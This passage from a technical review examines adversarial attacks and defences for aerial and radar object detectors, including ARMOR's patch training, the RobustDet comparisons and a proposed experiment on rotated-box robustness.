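| PGD on the box loss | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.0 |
| CWA | 11.1 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| DAG | 13.5 | 19.5 | 5.9 |

The reconstruction detector is better in every row, but it still loses more than three-quarters of its accuracy under every attack. The researchers concluded that accuracy under attack remains too low for practical use.

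The reconstruction loss probably added about 5 points to the detector's score under the DAG attack. Their ablation reports a 35.87% improvement, which fits the table much better as a relative gain than as percentage points. Without the loss, the detector scored between 10 and 14 under attack, so a gain of 35.87 points would put it between 46 and 50, but the table gives 19.5. A score of 14.3 raised by 35.87% comes to 19.5.

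RobustDet's scores here are also far below those that Dong and colleagues reported on Pascal VOC. Part of the reason may be that HRSC2016 has only 436 training images. A stronger attack could also explain the gap, since RobustDet lost nearly all its robustness when Li, Chen and Hu retested it with smaller PGD steps. The reconstruction detector also chooses its filters based on the input, so it may have the same weakness. Its scores should be treated as upper limits until someone repeats that test on it.

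Changing the backbone from VGG16 to ResNet50 made little difference. With the new filters, the ResNet50 version scored 16.5 to 18.6 under the four attacks on HRSC2016. This comparison doesn't appear to include an adversarially pre-trained backbone like the one Li, Chen and Hu used.

The gains over RobustDet were smaller on the other two datasets, at most 4.3 points on UCAS-AOD and 1.3 to 1.6 on DIOR. An undefended SSD fell to 1.4 on UCAS-AOD. Detection on that dataset was worse for vehicles than for the larger aircraft, and the attacks often left several overlapping boxes near one car. Overlapping boxes also appeared around tightly packed ships on HRSC2016, so the attacks disturbed the boxes as well as the classes.

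### Attacking several outputs and pre-training the backbone

More recently, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, generate training images by attacking the detector's class, box and confidence outputs, and use a class-aware loss to balance the object categories. They report substantial mAP gains under PGD on Pascal VOC and DIOR, and high accuracy on clean images. DIOR's standard labels are horizontal, so these results are almost certainly for horizontal boxes.

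This approach is close to the training step proposed for rotated boxes in the previous section, but that step's third objective is the angle instead of the confidence score. A rotated-box detector with a separate confidence output, as some YOLO versions have, would need four objectives. If training cycled through them, the angle would be the objective in a quarter of the batches.

Robustness can also come from pre-training. In *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024) pre-train a transformer backbone to reconstruct hidden parts of each image while an attack perturbs the input. This stage needs no box labels. On three datasets, they report better clean accuracy and better robustness than earlier pre-training methods, even when the detector's later training used no attacked images.

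This agrees with Li, Chen and Hu's finding that the backbone matters more than the choice of training attack. The abstract doesn't specify the box type, so the tests may include rotated-box detectors. But pre-training without box labels can't directly teach a network to predict angles, and the abstract reports no angle measurements.

### Random patches instead of computed attacks

*ARMOR* avoids computing attacks during training. It reports that adversarial training on its aerial images, starting from an existing detector, was highly unstable and performed poorly in every setting, but it gives no figures. The street dataset may have been too small, with only 780 training images, though a robust backbone and a lower learning rate might also have helped.

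ARMOR trains the detector in three phases. The first is ordinary fine-tuning. The second uses images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car has a patch of random pixels at its centre. A detector trained only on such images tends to treat any area that isn't black as a car, so the third phase mixes the original images back in.

The main tests place an adversarial patch on the roof of each car. The attacker computes a transfer patch on an undefended detector and a defence-aware patch on the defended model itself. The main score is the detector's average confidence across all cars in the test images. Detectors normally report a box only if its confidence is above 0.50.

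| Training (2026, YOLOv3, horizontal boxes) | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Also with masked backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
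| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Against the defence-aware patch, ARMOR has a confidence of 0.62, which is 0.32 higher than the next-best defence tested. Most of this gain comes from masking the background. Masking also causes many false detections, but the third phase removes most of them.

Simulated weather alone, however, raises AP under attack from 0.27 to 0.95, and full ARMOR adds only 0.02. AP depends on whether cars score higher than false detections, not on how high their scores are. In the detector trained with simulated weather, the patch lowers the cars' confidence to 0.14, but most cars still score higher than the false detections. Lowering the detection threshold would therefore recover many of them, at least in this scene. ARMOR's advantage is that it keeps cars above the usual threshold, so its operator doesn't have to guess a new one.

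The 0.32 gain also depends on the attack. The developers varied the defence-aware attack one setting at a time, and starting it from random pixels instead of the transfer patch lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. They didn't report combining the changes that helped the attacker. ARMOR is still ahead, because no other defence scored above 0.30, even under the original attack.

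Printed patches gave similar results. On real cars in the same street, average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning plus simulated weather, and 0.01 with no defence. Under motion blur, ARMOR did worse than the fine-tuned detector when there was no patch, with a confidence of 0.65 on fast-moving toy cars compared with 0.95. With a printed patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.23.

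ARMOR also worked on drone images of a car park, where confidence under the defence-aware patch was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for fine-tuning. On YOLOv11n, a recent detector with 3 million parameters, ARMOR scored 0.68 with or without a patch made for YOLOv3. This result is encouraging for drones, which need small models because their computing power is limited (Chen and Chu, 2024, *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*). But the test used only a transfer patch, so it doesn't show how YOLOv11n would do against an attacker who has its weights.

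These scores all measure whether the detector finds a car, not how well the box fits. The street test is also narrow, because its 63 images come from the end of the sequence that also supplied the training images.

### Does robust training help without an attacker?

*Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing* (Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer, 2021) concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to new places seem uncorrelated. Aerial detectors often have to work in places that their training images don't cover, and the paper tested whether adversarial training could help there by making models rely on more general features. Such a benefit could make the training worthwhile even where attacks are unlikely.

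Their test across places used segmentation rather than box detection. They trained a network to mark roofs in the AIRS dataset and tested it on the ISPRS dataset. The attack was a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 2. The scores are the IoU between predicted and true roof areas, in percent.

| Training (2021, segmentation, no boxes) | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | ISPRS, clean | ISPRS, attacked |
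|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| Ordinary, with two extra datasets | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Their conclusion is a little stronger than these numbers support. Adversarial training raised the clean score in the new place by 4 points, which could be chance but doesn't rule out a benefit. Extra data raised it by 22 points and also gave the best scores under this weak attack, although the attack lowered those scores by more than it lowered the adversarially trained network's.

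For detection, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues used versions of SSD with horizontal boxes. They tested each detector on the dataset it was trained on, because detectors transferred very badly between datasets. For computational reasons, they also replaced adversarial training with a penalty on how strongly the network's features respond to small pixel changes.

Across two backbones and three datasets, the penalty raised the score under attack by 7 points on average, with changes ranging from -2 to 19 points. Clean scores changed by less than a point on average, though one fell by 11. Extra data improved every clean score but barely changed the scores under attack, unlike in the segmentation test. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 1.5 metres of the true centre, so these scores don't show whether the boxes still fitted the objects.

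Results on radar images are more favourable. *A SAR Ship Detection Method Based on Adversarial Training* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used attacked images to improve ordinary ship detection, not to defend against attackers. They used Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and CenterNet, whose standard versions predict horizontal boxes.

| Training (2024, average of four detectors, horizontal boxes) | SSDD | SAR-Ship-Dataset | AIR-SARShip |
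|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Full method | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The full method keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, chooses the attack mainly by the larger of the class and box losses, and takes several attack steps for each weight update. These changes account for most of the gain on the first two datasets. On the third, nearly half of the average gain comes from YOLOv3 alone, whose score rose from 0.46 to 0.73.

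Training on attacked images can therefore improve clean detection when the method is designed to do so. The tables contain no scores under attack, so they don't show whether these detectors are robust. *SAR Image Ship Target Detection Adversarial Attack and Defence Generalization Research* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers defence itself, as well as attacks, for radar ship detectors.

### What carries over to rotated boxes

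Robustness of the class scores probably carries over at least partly from horizontal to rotated detectors, because both can use the same backbone and feature pyramid and both have to recognise a ship whichever way it points. The gain may be smaller in two-stage rotated detectors, because a wrong angle in the first stage makes the second stage classify the wrong part of the image.

Robustness in box position is less likely to carry over to rotated boxes, even without angle errors. If the predicted rotated box for a ship with an 8:1 aspect ratio is shifted sideways by a third of the ship's width, its IoU with the true box is only 0.50. With horizontal boxes, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.86 when the ship lies at 45 degrees. A horizontal-box detector can therefore score well under attack despite position errors that would make a rotated-box detector fail. The scores of 15 to 20 for attacked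 ships on HRSC2016 could well be lower with rotated boxes and otherwise identical training.

A horizontal box contains little information about an object's angle. Identical ships tilted 30 degrees in opposite directions have the same horizontal box, so a detector can learn perfectly robust horizontal boxes without learning to distinguish the two orientations. If it confused them after gaining an angle output, the predicted box would be 60 degrees off and have an IoU of only 0.08 with the true one.

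The network's features probably contain the ship's tilt, since the edges of the hull are easy to see. But horizontal-box training doesn't specifically protect that information from an attacker, and none of these results show whether it survives an attack.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would train horizontal and rotated detectors that are as alike as possible. Faster R-CNN and Oriented R-CNN are a natural pair because both have two stages and can use the same ResNet-50 backbone and feature pyramid. Robust starting weights are easy to obtain from RobustBench, a large public collection of adversarially trained classifiers that Li, Chen and Hu point to. Every detector should start from the same weights, including those then trained only on clean images.

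The labels must match too. DIOR-R is a relabelled version of DIOR, so comparing detectors trained on the two would mix the effect of labelling with that of box type. Taking one dataset with rotated labels and drawing the enclosing horizontal box around each label is safer. DOTA offers the widest range of shapes, while HRSC2016 takes less compute for a first test on ships.

Five detectors would be enough. Two have horizontal boxes, one trained on clean images and one on class and location attacks. Three have rotated boxes, trained on clean images, on class and location attacks, or on class, location and angle attacks. They support three comparisons:

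| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Rotated and horizontal, both trained on clean images | Does the angle output add a weakness? |
| Rotated and horizontal, both trained on class and location attacks | Does robust training work as well for rotated boxes? |
| Rotated, trained with and without angle attacks | Does angle training protect the angle, and does it weaken the class scores? |

All the rotated detectors should use the same angle encoding, preferably one without a boundary discontinuity, because the discontinuity could cause angle training to fail. A later experiment could change only the encoding.

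Separate PGD attacks would target each detector's class scores, location and total loss. The rotated detectors would also face an attack on the angle alone. The budgets should include 1, 2 and 4 as well as 8. The attacks need small steps, several random starts and candidate boxes recomputed after every step. Testing the horizontal detector's perturbations on the rotated one, and the reverse, would help check that the white-box attacks are strong enough.

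Scoring is difficult because mAP50 is a stricter test for long rotated boxes than for horizontal ones. Converting the rotated predictions to horizontal boxes doesn't solve this, because the score would then depend on the ships' orientation. For example, if the predicted angle of an 8:1 ship is off by 10 degrees, the horizontal boxes enclosing the prediction and the ground truth have an IoU of 0.77 when the ship lies at 45 degrees to the image edge, but 0.42 when it lies parallel to the edge.

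Matching detections to objects by class and centre, as Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues did with their 1.5-metre rule, treats both kinds of box alike. For moored ships, the distance limit should be less than half a ship's width, so that a detection can't match the neighbouring ship. A score based on this matching shows whether a detector still finds the object, while each detector's own mAP50 and mAP75 show how well its boxes fit.

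The angle error is the smaller angle between the predicted and true orientations, measured on objects that the detector finds both with and without the attack. The results should be separated by aspect ratio:

| Length to width | What to look for under the angle attack |
|---|---|
| below 1.5, without round objects | angle error, since mAP50 can't register a turn alone |
| 1.5 to 3 | a fall in mAP75, with mAP50 falling only after large turns |
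| 3 to 5 | falls in both, with mAP75 falling first |
| above 5 | a fall in mAP50 after turns of 10 to 16 degrees |

If the rotated detector trained on class and location attacks still found most long ships under the angle attack, but with a median angle error above 10 degrees, class robustness would have carried over without protecting the angle, and angle training would be worthwhile. If the error stayed at 2 or 3 degrees, ordinary robust training would be enough for long ships.

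Several training runs are necessary, because differences of a point or two can come from chance. HRSC2016's 444 test images should contain about 1,200 ships, judging by the dataset's average. A detection rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 3 points, even if every ship is treated as independent. By the previous section's estimates, free adversarial training of all five detectors would take about as much computation as 7 ordinary training runs, or 21 if each detector is trained three times. Adversarial training with ten-step attacks would take as much as 35 ordinary runs, or 105 if each detector is trained three times.

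A follow-up with patches could use the drone images that Sun, Guo and colleagues labelled for *EVD4UAV*. Its vehicle masks would let an experimenter cover the same share of each car's roof whichever way the car points. The defence could be ARMOR, with random patches at random angles during training, and the experimenter would record angle error as well as confidence.
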